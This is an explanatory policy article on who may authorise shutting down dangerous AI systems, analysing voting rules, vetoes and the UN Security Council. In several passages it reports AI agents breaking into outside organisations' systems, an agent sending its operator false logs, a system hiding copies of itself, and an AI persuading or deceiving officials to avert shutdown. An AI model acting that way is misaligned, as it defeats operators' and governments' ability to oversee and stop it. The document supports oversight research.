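# Vetoes and the authorisation of intervention against dangerous AI systems

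## What it means to intervene against an AI system without consent

Intervention without consent is action to stop or disable an AI system, or to coerce its operator, against the will of the operator, the state where the system runs, or both. The subject was mostly hypothetical until 2026, when models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the computers of outside organisations. No treaty in force settles who may decide to intervene in this way.

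Suppose a company based in Canada runs a model on rented servers in Ireland, Malaysia and Brazil. The model starts breaking into hospital networks in Japan, and the company cannot or will not stop it. The company is the operator, meaning the company, agency or person that runs the system. Canada is the home state because the company exists under Canadian law. Ireland, Malaysia and Brazil are host states because the servers are on their territory. Japan wants the model shut down, but the company and the servers are outside its territory.

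An AI system's operator may not be the firm that built the model. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical mid-sized company that licenses a leading developer's model, retrains it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a shared data centre. The resulting agent gets into the systems of a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and sends its operator false logs. The licence gives the developer no control over the retrained agent or its hardware, so the developer is the wrong company for a government to approach.

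### Who may order it, who can do it, what makes it lawful

Authorisation is a decision by a body entitled to permit or order an intervention. A body can have that right but no means of using it. Talk of a "kill switch" tends to blur the difference between being entitled to intervene and being able to.

The United States shows that a government can have the right to intervene against an AI system but lack the means. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if American officials decided tomorrow to cut off an escaped system's electricity, neither federal nor state authorities could legally do so quickly. If the firms involved would not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court. Even a valid order might achieve nothing, since in two recent events data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power at the site. Colgan and colleagues criticise current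 policy proposals for dwelling on who should decide and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

Under the bipartisan bill described in Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, the Department of Homeland Security could order the shutdown of systems it deems capable of catastrophic harm. California's plans go a little further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release of 18 November, recommends that state officials be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, this power would apply when a company refuses to contain its own system, and large developers would have to demonstrate in advance that they can switch their models off. Both measures are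 recommendations, and the legislature has yet to act on them.

A government can also use its power to intervene while the legal limits on that power are vague. In June 2026, the White House imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models without publicly explaining why, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (2026). Anthropic has since released both models. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that no specific statute or threshold limits when the executive may do this again. Cato is a libertarian think tank that distrusts most regulation, but its objection applies even if one wants the government to have this power, because a home state that can act against a dangerous model without giving reasons can also do so against a harmless one.

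### The measures, and whose consent they need

A state has authority over the companies and people on its own territory. It can also regulate what its companies do abroad, but it cannot send its police into another country to enforce the rules. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other. The Charter's two exceptions are self-defence against an armed attack and action that the Security Council authorises. A state may also consent to the use of force on its own territory.

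| Measure | Who carries it out | Whose consent it normally needs |
|---|---|---|
| Order to shut down | The operator or data centre, on the command of its home or host state | Nobody's beyond the commanding state's own legal process; a third state must persuade the home or host state to give the order |
| Withdrawal from a market | The regulator of that market | Nobody's abroad |
| Sanctions | Banks, customs and companies of the states that impose them | Nobody's in the target state |
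| Inspection | Inspectors with access to the data centre | The host state's, case by case or in advance by treaty |
| Seizure of servers | Police of the host state | The host state's; a warrant or statute replaces the operator's |
| Cyber operation | An intelligence agency or armed force | The host state's; governments disagree on which intrusions are unlawful without it |
| Armed strike | Armed forces | The host state's, unless the Security Council authorises the strike or the attacker acts in self-defence |

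As the table shows, Japan can bar the Canadian company from the Japanese market and freeze its assets there, but the servers in Ireland, Malaysia and Brazil would keep running. Any measure that acts directly on the servers needs another government's agreement or one of the Charter's exceptions. Plans for a coalition therefore tend to start with pressure and keep direct action in reserve. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists export controls, sanctions and visa bans, with disruption of forbidden projects "if needed".

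The measures can also be sorted by the damage they do. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, puts anything confined to a single data centre in Class 0. Class 1 covers shutting down computing clusters or whole cloud regions and cutting networks. Class 2 covers switching off power and production on a scale that would probably harm billions of people through the loss of medicine, food and water. Gruetzemacher reserves it for cases where the disempowerment of humanity is imminent. Each higher class needs authorisation at a higher level. In the example, one Irish court might be enough to authorise a Class 0 measure in Dublin, while a Class 1 measure across all the servers needs authorisation from three governments at once.

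Neither of these 2026 papers works out what happens when one of the three refuses. Colgan and colleagues consider only American domestic authority. Gruetzemacher observes that a system entrenched across borders will require either coordination or unilateral violations of other countries' sovereignty, but then sets geopolitics aside.

### What loss of control adds to the problem

Both papers belong to a young literature on "loss of control", a term that does not yet have an agreed definition. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, applies the term when human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, whose definition Gruetzemacher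 adopts, is stricter. It requires that the system operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. A council using this stricter definition would have to find that regaining control was already that difficult before it could act, while one using RAND's could act earlier. The safety organisation Apollo Research reviewed 130 works on the subject, found similarly diverse definitions and extracted 12 concrete scenarios instead.

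The House of Lords Library reports that experts disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk. Somani and colleagues find no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. So the states in the example could easily spend their first meeting debating whether they face an emergency.

Government preparations are uneven. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, found that the British government lacked the powers to intervene in a crisis, according to Whittaker's summary of its report in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. California, New York and the European Union require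 companies to report incidents, but The Future Society's *AI security policy* points out that no American federal plan governs what happens after a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

Much of governments' long experience of acting against other states' weapons applies poorly to AI systems. A trained model is a set of files that can be copied, unlike a uranium enrichment plant. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so, as Colgan and colleagues observe, the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than the sites that could have produced it. For open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, there may be no central operator for a government to give orders to. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes companies running two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, on their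 own machines, and compares the models' capabilities to those of Anthropic's Mythos. According to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the California report also concedes that models already on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

Because an AI system can copy itself, even a successful intervention may not last. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which halts an incident, from neutralisation, which removes the threat before anyone restores the network. An escaped system could in principle hide pieces of itself on consumer devices and reassemble when restrictions ease. This is a thought experiment, and the system would need considerable skill at hacking or persuasion to set this up. But if it is even roughly right, the states that authorised the intervention would also have to agree on when to end it.

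Building a weapon also usually takes months or years, which leaves time for diplomacy, whereas Gruetzemacher warns that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. Gruetzemacher describes a short window in which an escaped system still depends on computers that people can identify. Current reporting rules are too slow for this. California's deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is 15 days, according to CalMatters, and the new recommendations would cut it to 48 hours.

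One remedy is to decide in advance when to intervene. Gruetzemacher proposes automatic "circuit breakers" for accidents, such as many AI agents interacting faster than people can supervise them. These would resemble the rules that halt stock trading in a steep fall and the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. Gruetzemacher prefers to have officials authorise each step individually when a system deliberately resists control. Automatic triggers are also poorly suited to the most drastic measures, because a false alarm at Class 2 would itself be a catastrophe. Fast intervention is therefore easiest to arrange where an error would do little harm.

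Intervention also raises the question of who owns the systems. Colgan and colleagues set out a six-step ladder of responses, from monitoring, through disconnecting and shutting down the model, to cutting the electricity. Developers, cloud providers, data centre operators and internet carriers act on the first five steps, and government is named only on the last. The Security Council, however, deals mainly with states. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* argues that the Council's founders designed it for identifiable actors and attributable conduct, and that members have barely worked out when AI would count as a threat to the peace under Article 39 of the Charter, a finding that allows coercive measures.

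Private ownership also has an advantage. A company, unlike a foreign army, has a home state that can command it, so Japan's problem is much smaller if Canada is willing to act. The problem is harder when the home state shields the company because it profits from it or depends on its technology.

### The vocabulary of decision rules

Suppose the states in the example had formed a council of ten with the power to order the servers switched off. Nine members want to give the order, and Malaysia objects. A decision rule sets who votes, how many must agree, and what happens if too few do.

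- A veto is the power of one member to block a decision that the others support. If Malaysia holds one, the order fails.
- Consensus is a rule under which a decision fails if any member objects, so that every member has a veto. The order would fail just the same if Brazil were the one objecting.
- A qualified majority is a required share of votes above one half. At two thirds, seven votes out of ten suffice and the order passes.
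- Reverse consensus is a rule under which a measure goes ahead unless all members, or a stated large majority, vote to stop it. Malaysia would have to win over the other nine, or most of them. The World Trade Organization adopts the rulings of its dispute panels in this way.
- The default is what happens when members reach no decision. If the council cannot meet until Monday, the default determines whether the model runs all weekend.

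Proposals differ on whether an AI system keeps running while a court considers shutting it down. On the court route that Colgan and colleagues describe, the system runs until a judge rules. Under California's proposal, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a shutdown order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. The model would therefore be off during the argument, even if the same judges heard the same evidence as on the first route. Gruetzemacher similarly wants a circuit breaker to disconnect the system by default if someone has compromised the breaker.

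When the default is to act, the trigger for intervention matters more. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* asks for objective, verifiable findings before a governor may act. It cites the pandemic, when several American states restricted emergency powers only after governors had used them. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* offers eight criteria for officials to apply in sequence before escalating an incident across borders. Such criteria can shorten the argument over whether an emergency exists, but somebody still has to judge whether the facts meet them.

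Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI system could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order its shutdown. To block a shutdown, it would need to sway one member of the council under consensus, but nearly all of them under reverse consensus. However, reverse consensus would also make it much easier for a government to have a rival's harmless model switched off.

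## How a voting rule trades missed dangers against false alarms

A council that rules on suspect AI systems can miss a danger by failing to act against a dangerous system, or raise a false alarm by acting against a harmless one. If the council requires more votes before it acts, it will raise fewer false alarms but miss more dangers. A model with five members illustrates how steep this trade-off is.

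### Five members who judge independently

Suppose each of the five independently examines a system and votes on whether to stop it. All of them want to stop dangerous systems and leave harmless ones alone. In this made-up example, each correctly identifies a dangerous system with probability 0.8 and mistakes a harmless one for dangerous with probability 0.1.

Say the rule is three votes out of five and the system is dangerous. The probability that three particular members vote to stop it while the other two do not is 0.8³ × 0.2², or about 0.02. There are ten ways to pick three members out of five, so the probability of exactly three votes is 0.2048. The probability of exactly four is 0.4096, and of all five 0.3277. Any of these is enough, so the council stops the system with probability 0.942. In general, if each of n members votes to stop the system with probability p, the chance of at least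 k votes is

P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n. For a harmless system, p is 0.1 instead of 0.8.

| Votes needed | Dangerous systems stopped | Harmless systems stopped | Dangerous systems stopped if one member always votes no | The same if two members always vote no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 41% | 99.8% | 99.2% |
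| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 8.1% | 97.3% | 89.6% |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 0.9% | 81.9% | 51.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 0.05% | 41.0% | 0% |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 0.001% | 0% | 0% |

If a five-member council must be unanimous to stop a system, it almost never stops a harmless one, but it lets two out of three dangerous ones run, even though each member correctly identifies 80% of dangerous systems. If one vote is enough, the council stops nearly every dangerous system but also 41% of harmless ones. Requiring three of five votes lowers the detection rate by about six percentage points compared with requiring one, but cuts the false alarm rate from 41% to 0.9%.

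In a body of five, consensus requires all five votes to authorise an intervention. Under the strictest form of reverse consensus, only a unanimous vote can halt a measure, so one vote in favour is enough for it to proceed. One vote is also enough to stop a system under a treaty that requires unanimity to let it continue.

The comparison between approval by all and approval by any comes from economics. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, asked how an organisation's structure combines the errors of the people in it. In their hierarchy, a project needs the approval of two bureaus in turn. In their polyarchy, a project that one firm rejects can still go to another. Their 1985 discussion paper proves that the polyarchy accepts more of the good projects and more of the bad ones, however one defines good and bad. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies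 and Polyarchies*, applied the formula above to committees with any threshold. They found that a larger committee should require more votes, but the threshold should grow more slowly than the membership. If members make both kinds of error equally often, the threshold should rise by roughly one vote for every two members added.

### When a member is the target

So far all five members have wanted the same thing. If one of them is the operator's home state and votes no whatever the evidence, a unanimity rule stops no dangerous systems. The UN Security Council is in this position when a permanent member is accused. A three-of-five rule still stops 81.9% of dangerous systems, because at least three of the four honest members are usually right. If an ally of the home state also always votes no, all three remaining members have to agree and the figure falls to 51.2%. With a second ally it falls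 to zero, so a majority rule can protect the council from at most two interested members.

Barring the target from voting helps a little, but requiring unanimity among the other four would still stop only 41% of dangerous systems.

A member's interests can also lead it to vote for stopping harmless systems. If one member is a commercial or military rival of the target and always votes to stop its systems, a three-of-five rule stops 5.2% of the harmless ones instead of 0.9%. With two such rivals, it stops 27%. Where one vote suffices, a single rival can have all of the target's harmless systems switched off. A lower threshold therefore makes it harder for a target to shield its own systems, but easier for a rival to get harmless ones stopped by making false claims.

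### What each mistake costs

The best rule depends on how common dangerous systems are and how much worse it is to miss one than to stop a harmless one. Suppose the honest council reviews 10,000 systems, of which 100 are dangerous. If one vote is enough to stop a system, the council stops nearly all the dangerous ones, along with about 4,050 harmless ones. Requiring three of five votes stops 94 dangerous systems and 85 harmless ones. Requiring unanimity stops 33 dangerous systems and probably no harmless ones.

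Let a missed danger cost m times as much as a false alarm. If a rule stops a share D of the dangerous systems and a share F of the harmless ones, its expected cost per system is

0.01 × (1 − D) × m + 0.99 × F.

Moving from unanimity to three of five raises D by 0.614 and F by 0.00855. This is worth doing if 0.00614 × m exceeds 0.00846, which happens when m is above about 1.4. Moving from three of five to a single vote raises D by only 0.058 and F by 0.401, which is worth doing only if m is above about 690. Among these three rules, three of five is therefore best when a missed danger is between about 1.4 and 690 times as bad as a false alarm.

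This range is so wide partly because the comparison leaves out two of five and four of five. When all five thresholds are available, unanimity is best below about 0.11, four of five from there to about 3.9, three of five from 3.9 to about 141, and two of five from 141 to about 5,075. Above that, a single vote should be enough. Each boundary is 36 times the one before it because changing one vote from against to stop multiplies the odds that the system is dangerous by 8 × 4.5. A vote to stop is 8 times as likely when the system is dangerous as when it is harmless, and a vote against is 4.5 times as likely when it is harmless as when it is dangerous.

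Unanimity is thus the right rule only if a false alarm is at least nine times as bad as a missed danger. That sounds absurd for a measure such as suspending one company's model over a weekend, but not for Gruetzemacher's Class 2 measures, which would themselves be a catastrophe. The same council could reasonably require two votes for a weekend suspension and five for a Class 2 measure. The boundaries also depend on the base rate. If 10% of suspect systems were dangerous instead of 1%, all of the boundaries would be eleven times lower. Governments have no good estimate of that rate, so the boundaries are rough orders of magnitude at best.

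### Shared intelligence

The model's most doubtful assumption is that the members err independently. Governments share intelligence, and in an emergency all five might rely on the same technical report from the same developer. If they do, they will make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, where all five always vote alike, every voting rule stops 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of harmless ones, just as one member deciding alone would.

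A halfway case is more realistic. Suppose that all five adopt one shared assessment half the time and judge independently the other half. A three-of-five rule then stops 87% of dangerous systems and 5.4% of harmless ones, while unanimity stops 56% and 5.0%. Requiring unanimity barely reduces false alarms, because most of the remaining ones come from the shared assessment, but it misses many more dangerous systems.

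Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) make the general point in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that a majority vote reduces systematic bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent. A second source of evidence may therefore help a council more than a higher voting threshold.

### Voters who second-guess each other

The model also assumes that each member votes according to their own judgement. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed that voting this way can be a mistake under unanimity, even when all the voters want the right verdict. Their argument is about juries, but it also applies to the council.

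Under unanimity, a member that has examined a system and thinks it harmless can change the outcome only if the other four have all voted to stop the system. Four such votes are 8⁴, or 4,096, times as likely if the system is dangerous as if it is harmless. The member's own judgement reduces the odds of danger by a factor of 4.5 and the low base rate reduces them by a factor of 99, which leaves odds of about nine to one that the system is dangerous. The member should therefore vote to stop the system even though its own examination suggested the system was harmless.

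But the other members reason in the same way, and if everyone always voted yes, the votes would carry no information. The outcome therefore lies between members always voting yes and members voting only on their own judgement. Let s be the probability that a member votes to stop a system that it thinks harmless. It then votes to stop dangerous systems with probability a = 0.8 + 0.2s and harmless ones with probability b = 0.1 + 0.9s. If a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a member that thinks a system harmless is indifferent between voting yes and no when (a/b)⁴ = 99 × 4.5 / 100, which gives s of about 0.59.

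With that much second-guessing, unanimity stops 65% of dangerous systems and 10% of harmless ones. A three-of-five rule stops 94.2% of dangerous systems and 0.9% of harmless ones, so unanimity loses its one advantage, a very low rate of false alarms. Honest voting is also each member's best choice under the three-of-five rule. Feddersen and Pesendorfer also found that a larger jury may convict the innocent more often. The same happens here, as going from five members to ten increases the share of harmless systems that unanimity stops from 10% to 12%.

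Real people vote like this to some extent. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six people faced a decision similar to a jury's. Under a unanimity rule, a large fraction of those whose private information pointed to innocence voted for the equivalent of conviction. However, not all of the groups' decisions matched the theory.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* replies to this line of work by adding mistrials and communication between jurors to the models. Like a mistrial, a failed council vote need not be final, since members can meet again with better evidence. And if five members who want the same thing share their honest assessments before voting, they will all reach the same conclusion, and unanimity will work as well as a three-of-five rule. But governments probably would not be so open about secret intelligence, and a member that is itself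 the target has a strong reason to lie.

### Where anyone may act

The figures for one of five also apply if there is no council and each of five states is able and free to disable a system alone. The most alarmed state then decides for everyone, a problem Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

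In their model, each of N actors estimates the true value of an initiative with a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, a single actor would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one does is about half. None of them is selfish or biased, and the increase comes purely from the number of people free to act.

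One over-confident state can cause more harmless systems to be stopped. Suppose one of the five states calls half of all harmless systems dangerous, while the other four keep their rate of 10%. If any state may act alone, the share of harmless systems stopped rises from 41% to 67%. If three of the five must agree, it rises from 0.9% to 2.8%.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that a veto creates the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. If any member can block an intervention, the least alarmed member decides for everybody. They illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses.

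One remedy they propose is for each actor to act only if the initiative looks clearly good, and to set a higher bar the more others could act. In one version of their model, the best bar is 0.54 standard deviations with two actors and one standard deviation with four. This requires no communication, so rival states could in principle do it without trusting each other. Another remedy is for everyone who could act to hold a majority vote and abide by it. In their simulations, this does almost as well as perfect knowledge would.

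The strongest evidence against such deference is a historical example that Bostrom and colleagues raise themselves. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, emphasises this concession. But leaks seem a poor guide to air strikes or cyber operations, because a leaker like Ellsberg mainly endangers himself, whereas a state that attacks a data centre may start a war.

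A vote among those able to act has the further weakness of excluding everyone who would suffer from the action but could not carry it out, and any state that decided against building the means. Most countries could not disable a foreign data centre, so they would have no say.

### The time and bargaining that agreement takes

In the model, votes are instant and use no resources. Suppose instead that each of five governments takes a day on average to decide, with some taking an hour and others several days. If their decision times are independent and exponentially distributed, the first government is ready after about 5 hours on average, the third after 19 and the last after 55. Even if every government votes yes, requiring all five votes instead of three adds a day and a half on average, and an escaped system can do a lot in that time.

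Bargaining adds to the delay. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962) describes two costs that a person considers when choosing a voting rule. One is the harm that others' decisions may do to that person, which falls as more people have to agree and reaches zero at unanimity. The other is the cost of reaching agreement, which rises with the number required, dramatically so near unanimity. The best rule minimises the sum of the two, and it need not be the same for every kind of decision.

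The sharp rise comes from a change in bargaining power. Under majority rule, a member that asks too much for its vote loses out because the others can turn to someone else. Under unanimity, the others need every member's vote, so any member can gain by holding out. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter of the same book, Buchanan and Tullock describe towns where a landowner who wants an exemption from the zoning rules needs the consent of 80% of the neighbouring owners. This is much easier to get than 100%, since no single neighbour can hold out for a payment. A state whose vote decides whether a dangerous model keeps running could demand a great deal, such as access to the model.

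Buchanan and Tullock's theory also explains why states might insist on a veto anyway. They expect people to accept long, difficult bargaining in exchange for a rule close to unanimity when a collective decision could severely harm them, for instance by taking their property. A government with a large AI industry is in this position. It would weigh the systems it wants stopped against the ones it might lose, and the larger its industry, the more it has to lose.

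### Members who ignore the vote

Finally, the model assumes that decisions are carried out. A national court can send the police, but a council of states usually depends on its members to comply. Maggi and Morelli (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, ask which voting rules can last when nobody can force a sovereign country to obey.

In the 2003 draft of the article, joint action works only if every member takes part, as with export controls that one defector could undermine. An outvoted member compares what it saves by refusing now with what it loses if cooperation then ends for good. Suppose joint action is worth 1 to each of five governments, and costs those in favour 0.5 and those against 1.6. Each government is equally likely to be for or against action on any future issue. The best rule requires three of the five votes. An outvoted government saves 0.6 by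 refusing, while the future benefits it puts at risk average 0.078 per decision. It will comply only if it values each decision at least 88% as much as the one before.

If governments are less patient than that, they will not keep to majority rule, and the best rule they will keep to is unanimity, because it never requires a government to act against its will. Raising the threshold to four of five does not help, since the one outvoted government would still save 0.6 by refusing. Maggi and Morelli find that majority rule is easier to sustain when members have similar preferences, when they decide things often and when the stakes are low. An organisation that handles both technical and sensitive matters can do best with majority rule for the technical ones and unanimity for the sensitive ones, as in the European Union, which requires unanimity on foreign policy.

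A council for dangerous AI systems would vote rarely, on matters of the highest stakes, and its members would include rivals. These conditions push states towards requiring unanimity, but they are also the conditions under which unanimity performs worst when a member has a stake in the outcome.

Maggi and Morelli show that if action can work without every member, a "coalition of the willing" can still go ahead while the others stay out. Sanctions by three large economies may be enough, for example. But members can also ignore a vote against acting. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations, one of which wants to vote but will act whatever the result. They see a case for excluding it, though exclusion would not stop it from acting and would return the other four to a situation where any nation may act on its own.

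In Maggi and Morelli's basic model, all members are equal. They suggest in their closing remarks that if some members were more powerful, the best workable rule might give vetoes only to those members. A powerful country has less to lose if the organisation breaks up, so the others cannot punish it as severely. They offer this as an intuition and do not prove it.

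## The UN Security Council's veto, and the attempt of 1946 to remove it

The UN Security Council is the only body that can order every government in the world to act against a dangerous AI system. Five of its fifteen members are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly elects the other ten to two-year terms. All UN members have promised in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. But an enforcement measure fails if any permanent member votes against it, even if all the others vote for it.

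### From a threat to the peace to an order

Suppose Japan asks the Council to stop the Canadian company's model, which is attacking Japanese hospitals from servers in Ireland, Malaysia and Brazil. The Council would act under Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers enforcement.

Under Article 39, the Security Council must find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression before it can authorise intervention. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has interpreted the term broadly. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in Africa a threat to international peace and security, although a virus has no intent and no government behind it. A runaway AI model could qualify on the same reasoning.

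Article 41 then lets the Council order measures short of armed force. Its examples include cutting off trade and interrupting postal, telegraphic, radio and "other means of communication". That wording would cover the internet, though it was written in 1945. The Council could therefore order Ireland, Malaysia and Brazil to disconnect the servers, and every other state to freeze the company's assets. It has ordered asset freezes against named companies before, including North Korean arms traders.

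If measures short of force would be inadequate, or have already proved so, Article 42 lets the Council use air, sea or land forces. The founders expected states to put troops at the Council's disposal, but no state ever signed an agreement to do so. Instead, the Council authorises willing states to use force, as it did in 1990 for the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Shutting down an AI system would work in the same way. The Council would make the decision, and national police, network operators or armed forces would have to carry it out.

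The Council can also give orders before anything has gone wrong. Resolution 1540 of 2004 obliges all states to pass laws banning non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could oblige them to create the legal power to shut down a runaway model quickly, a power even the United States lacks.

Each of these decisions needs nine votes out of fifteen and no vote against from a permanent member. The text of Article 27(3) requires the "concurring votes" of all five permanent members, but the Council has long not counted an abstention as a veto, and the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971. Seven elected members can also block a measure by withholding their votes, since that leaves only eight. If a draft fails, the model keeps running by default.

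In the model from the previous section, each member correctly identifies a dangerous system with probability 0.8. If every permanent member that doubts the danger votes no, the Council can act only when all five are right, which happens with probability 0.8⁵, or 0.328. It also needs at least four of the ten elected members to be right, which is nearly certain, so it stops about 33% of dangerous systems. Without the veto, a rule requiring nine votes of fifteen would stop 98% of dangerous systems and only about three in a million harmless ones.

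Abstentions close part of this gap. If permanent members that doubt the danger abstain half the time instead of voting no, the Council stops 59% of dangerous systems. But these figures all assume that no permanent member has a stake in the outcome. If even one permanent member always votes no, the figures fall to zero.

The permanent members also affect how long a decision takes. On 23 March 2020, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a worldwide ceasefire so that countries could fight Covid-19. The Council took 100 days to adopt a resolution supporting his call, largely because the United States and China disagreed about whether to mention the World Health Organization.

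### Why a permanent member can vote in its own case

Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting on decisions under Chapter VI, and on one related kind of decision about regional settlement. Chapter VI covers the peaceful settlement of disputes and lets the Council investigate a dispute and recommend a solution. The duty to abstain does not apply to Chapter VII, which covers sanctions and the use of force. Even where the duty applies, members have rarely observed it since about 1960.

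The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain created the gap deliberately at Yalta in 1945. They agreed that a great power should have to listen to a complaint against it, but that nobody should be able to use the Council to coerce it.

This matters a great deal for AI because nearly all of the leading developers are American or Chinese. If the company in the example were based in California instead of Canada, the United States could veto an order to disconnect its servers in Ireland or freeze its assets in Japan, without claiming that the model was safe. Canada has no veto, but it could ask the United States to use one on its behalf. Japan is therefore most likely to get an order from the Council when neither the model's home state nor the states hosting it have a close ally among the five permanent members.

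Any permanent member of the Security Council can block the removal of the veto, because amending the UN Charter requires the consent of two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members.

### What the Council has done about AI

The United Kingdom convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. The United States convened another in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Members have also hosted informal "Arria-formula" meetings on AI, at which the Council cannot take decisions.

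At first, members differed more about the uses of AI than about whether the UN should have a role. In 2023 China feared that AI could become a "runaway horse", while the United States opposed its use for censorship and repression, according to The Indian Express. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Council's December 2024 meeting that there was no evidence of an existential risk from current AI, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*. At the same meeting, Russia warned against rules imposed by the West.

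The American position had hardened by September 2025, when South Korea chaired an open debate. The United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Russia argued that the Council would only duplicate work going on elsewhere, according to the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’* records that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, told the debate that scientists still did not know how to design AI systems that would not harm people. On 31 December, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and security, which the Stimson Center notes takes no position on how to govern the technology.

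Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, describes the meeting of 23 September 2026 as the Council's first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France convened it after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems. Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told ambassadors that the dangers were "real and imminent". He rejected the developers' claim that they are trapped in a race, saying they could choose to slow down. He also called for governments to license the most advanced systems.

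The heads of two of those developers also spoke. The Indian Express reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned of a possible risk to all humanity that no company or nation could manage alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted governments that answer to their citizens, rather than laboratories in San Francisco, to shape the most important decisions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that it should share best practices and not build "a global regulatory scheme". The two American companies were therefore asking for more international cooperation than their own government would accept. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders.

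These positions are closer on emergencies than they sound. Kratsios was rejecting a permanent system of regulation, which is different from a single order to disconnect a runaway model. Fu Cong's support for emergency response does not commit China to accept an order against a Chinese company. Two days after the meeting, the two countries announced a bilateral channel for discussing AI incidents, but they set it up outside the Council.

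The debate on 24 November 2026 returned to armed conflict. Latvia, which held the presidency, chose the theme of resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change, according to WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026). Guterres asked for common baselines for the most advanced AI systems, methods for verifying risks, and independent oversight. He also wanted the companies that build these systems to be accountable, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

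Governments were more cautious. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, argued that the foundations of international security, including the Charter and the responsibility of states, were as relevant as ever, according to TASS's *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes*. India wanted the use of new technologies in conflicts to respect sovereignty, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). Neither position is easy to reconcile with a shutdown order that the host state opposes.

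After more than three years of meetings, the Council has not adopted a resolution on AI. In September 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation reviewed the Council's work and listed debates, statements and warnings. No draft resolution appears to have become public since. A permanent member seldom needs to cast a veto when everyone knows that it would, though the lack of a resolution does not prove that anybody threatened one.

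The NYU Center also argues that a new Council body for AI would need more agreement among the permanent members than now exists. It recommends regular briefings and a clearer understanding of when AI endangers peace under Article 39. Such an understanding would be worth having because it could spare members an argument about definitions during an emergency, though they would still have to vote.

### Ways round the veto

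UN members have found several ways to act when a permanent member blocks the Council, but those that are available more often can achieve less.

| Route | Who votes, and the threshold | What it can produce | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
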